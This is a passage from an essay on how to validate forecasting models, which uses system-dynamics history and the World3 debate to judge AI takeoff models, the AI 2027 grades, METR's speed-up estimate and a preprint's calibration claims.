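Sterman applied this to his own model of energy and the American economy. Simulated investment had a typical error of 11.7 per cent, but almost 90 per cent of the squared error was in the third part. This didn't worry him, because actual investment had risen and fallen with the business cycle, which he had deliberately left out of the model. Energy prices had a typical error of 14 per cent, and most of that was in the first part. The model had missed much of the fall in prices before 1970.

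A takeoff modeller can't dismiss the third part so easily. In this invented example, an AI capability index rises steadily while the model predicts an acceleration:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 130 | 137 | 144 | 151 | 158 | 193 |
| Simulated score | 132 | 136 | 142 | 150 | 160 | 240 |

Over the first five years, the typical error is 1.7 points, and 99 per cent of the squared error is in the third part, where random noise would also appear. But the errors follow a pattern. The simulation starts too high, then runs too low, and ends too high, because its yearly gain grows from 4 points to 10 while the real gain stays at 7. By year 10, the simulated score is 47 points too high. The modeller would notice this early by comparing the yearly gains instead of relying on the summary statistics. Sterman also says nothing can replace plotting the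 two series together.

Barlas considers standard statistical tests practically impossible to apply to a single boom or a surge that levels off. He recommends comparing visible features of the modeled and observed curves, such as the height of a peak. Before any AI takeoff, the useful features to compare are the yearly gain and whether it is rising.

### Confirmation without proof

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can prove that a numerical model of a natural system is true. Such systems are open to influences that the model leaves out, and several models, including wrong ones, can produce the same results. A successful prediction therefore confirms a model only in part.

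That argument was about the earth sciences, but it applies at least as well to AI research, where people also react to forecasts. It doesn't imply that all models are equally good. A successful prediction is the strongest evidence for a model when a serious rival would have failed. In the example above, a correct prediction of threefold growth supports the weak and strong models equally, but a measurement taken when AI's weight is 50 per cent would favour one of them.

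System dynamicists reached a similar view earlier. Forrester wrote in 1961 that people should judge a model by its suitability for a particular purpose. Sterman goes further and calls validation a social process in which builders and users gain confidence in a model. That describes how organisations come to use models, but people can become confident for bad reasons. A government shouldn't trust a takeoff model more just because its builders and their colleagues find it convincing.

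### The dispute over *World Dynamics*

Forrester's work led to the best-known dispute about validating a model of the distant future. His 1971 book *World Dynamics* simulated population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution for the whole planet. In its main scenario, growth overshot what the Earth could support and then reversed during the 21st century. Donella Meadows and colleagues developed a more detailed model, World3, for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), and it gave similar results.

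In a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data", the economist William Nordhaus objected that Forrester had drawn none of his model's relationships from data or empirical studies. He also criticised individual assumptions, including those about population, and argued that the model understated how much technology could relieve shortages.

Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974. One of their main points was that Nordhaus had compared single links in the model with data in which several influences changed at once. Suppose that more food raises the birth rate and a higher standard of living lowers it. Richer countries have more of both, so their birth rates can be lower even though food by itself raises them. A critic who plotted birth rates against food supplies would wrongly reject the link. Sterman, who worked in the same tradition at MIT, agreed that Nordhaus had made this mistake.

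The reply is right about how to test a single link, and AI researchers could make the same mistake. If companies with larger staffs also have more chips, a plot of progress against staff numbers doesn't show what extra staff achieve. But the reply doesn't supply the missing measurements, so a modeller who rejects a comparison with overall trends still needs other evidence for each link, such as an experiment that changes the number of staff but not the number of chips.

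In 2008, Graham Turner compared the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* with 30 years of data and found that the closest match was the book's standard scenario, which ends in collapse. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and a later version of the model, and two scenarios fitted best. In one, pollution causes a collapse, while in the other, technology prevents the worst of the decline. The scenarios had not diverged much up to then.

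Both comparisons mainly tested the period of growth, which the scenarios share. They give some support to the model's account of how population and industry expanded, but very little to its prediction of collapse, which depends on feedback that had not yet become strong. Similarly, if a takeoff model correctly predicts AI progress up to 2025, that gives some support to its account of progress so far but very little to its prediction of takeoff.

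### Predictions that have started to come due

*AI 2027* can already be checked in part because it makes many specific predictions with early dates. The AI Futures Project graded those for 2025 and concluded that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A later grading gave about 75 per cent. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If the later acceleration is slower by the same proportion, dividing 23 months by those percentages moves the date to about March 2028 or November 2027.

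The grades are evidence against the scenario's starting speed, but they are much weaker evidence about its feedback parameters, which mainly affect later years. In the one-line model, the starting speed explained about 93 per cent of the variance after one year. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the feedback and still received a grade of 65 per cent.

Changes in the grade over time are more useful. If a scenario assumes too much feedback, its predicted pace keeps rising while the real pace doesn't, so the grade should fall. The grade rose instead, which slightly favours the scenario's feedback over much weaker feedback. But the grade also depends on which quantities the forecasters include and how they average them, so a change of ten points could easily have another cause.

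The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure, has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, even though companies kept adding staff and chips. With inputs growing so fast, strong feedback should have sped up progress.

Suppose inputs triple every year, λ is 0.5, and efficiency starts out tripling every year. Efficiency growth then stays constant only if E is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which, together with the tripling of efficiency, would raise the index by about 17 points a year. If E had been 0.9, the index would have been rising by about 21 points a year after one year and 25 after two. The steady trend therefore counts against values of E close to or above 1 for the period as a whole. This conclusion is weaker if λ is lower, since with a λ of 0.2, growth would stay constant at an E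 of 0.8. The trend also can't show what E will be once AI does much more of the research.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points towards stronger feedback. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up there in the year from October 2025 and attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. Applying that share to the logarithm of the speed-up gives a factor of about 1.7 for AI's contribution, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.3. This is compatible with Anthropic's view that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably fell short of the doubling threshold in the company's safety policy. The declaration a day later was based on future models, so it adds no evidence about past progress.

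METR's result can be compared with estimates of gains in AI researchers' output. The table shows how much faster the index would rise for different gains, based on the growth rates above and assuming no delay before improvements arrive and no duplicated effort (λ = 1).

| Gain in researchers' output | Labour has a weight of one-third | Research depends only on labour |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.1 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
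| Fourfold | 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 times as fast |
| 12-fold | 1.5 times as fast | 5.6 times as fast |

If labour has a weight of only one-third, even a fourfold gain gives a result below METR's range. Duplicated effort would lower every figure in the table. METR's finding is therefore evidence against models that combine a small productivity gain with a small role for labour, and against a 12-fold gain throughout the year in research that depends only on labour. However, some of the benchmark gains may have come from changes that a simple measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

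The faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show that E is above 1. A single large increase in research effort would also speed up progress, though the effect would fade as ideas became harder to find. To distinguish between these explanations, METR would need to repeat the measurement and allow for growth in staff and chips. The result also doesn't necessarily conflict with the steady ECI trend, because one company can progress faster while it catches up with or overtakes others without changing the trend in the industry's best score.

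Before this evidence arrived, forecasters disagreed about how likely a larger acceleration was. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 8 per cent.

The deadline is still too far away to score either group's forecasts, but both groups can update them. Suppose METR's findings at Anthropic are three times as likely in a world heading for that acceleration as in one that isn't. The experts' 20 per cent should then rise to about 43 per cent, and the superforecasters' 8 per cent to about 21 per cent. The factor of three is an illustration, and someone who thinks Anthropic is unrepresentative should use a smaller one. The groups would still disagree because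 they started with different probabilities.

Predictions about automation need to be graded separately from predictions about acceleration. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. He and the superforecasters could both be right, because full automation doesn't make progress accelerate if r is too low.

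### Checks on facts the modeller did not fit

A modeller can always match a number that she used to set the parameters. A stronger check is whether the model matches an untargeted fact, meaning one not used to fit it. She should write down such facts before running the model, and confirm that neither the parameter values nor the form of the equations already guarantees a match. To test the feedback, she needs a fact that a version without feedback would get wrong.

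One way to test a model's equations without data from a takeoff is to check them against how AI companies divide their research budgets. In a Cobb-Douglas function with fixed weights, a company that minimises its costs spends a constant share of its budget on each input, whatever happens to prices. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research computing power going to AI coding, which no choice of fixed weights predicts. A modeller could allow AI's weight to rise as it learns to do more tasks, or conclude that OpenAI had previously been spending far too little on AI labour.

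A preprint from 2025 or later, *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, illustrates how such checks can go wrong. In its model, productivity growth accelerates as AI does more research, and the regime changes when the stock of AI capital passes a threshold. The preprint reports an "out-of-sample" test in which the model's results differ from historical benchmarks by only 6.7 per cent on average, but this close match provides almost no independent support for the model.

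The preprint sets its AI parameters using information from 2024 and 2025, and all four of its comparisons are for 2024. It also constructs its own benchmarks from proxies and other indirect evidence. One comparison checks a simulated AI investment share of 1.9 per cent of GDP against a benchmark of 2 per cent, but the model starts with a share of 2 per cent.

The other evidence has similar problems. The preprint lists stable economic growth despite rising research effort among the facts that the authors did not target, but later says that the model reproduces this pattern "by construction". It also describes the date of the regime change, about 46 years away, as not directly targeted, but the table of calibration targets includes that date, and the authors used it to set the threshold.

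Readers can catch many of these problems by listing the numbers that went into the model and the numbers presented as successes, then crossing out any success that was also an input or that follows from the equations at every parameter value. A fairer test would have been to set the parameters using only data available in 2020 and compare the model's predictions for 2024 with figures published by someone else.
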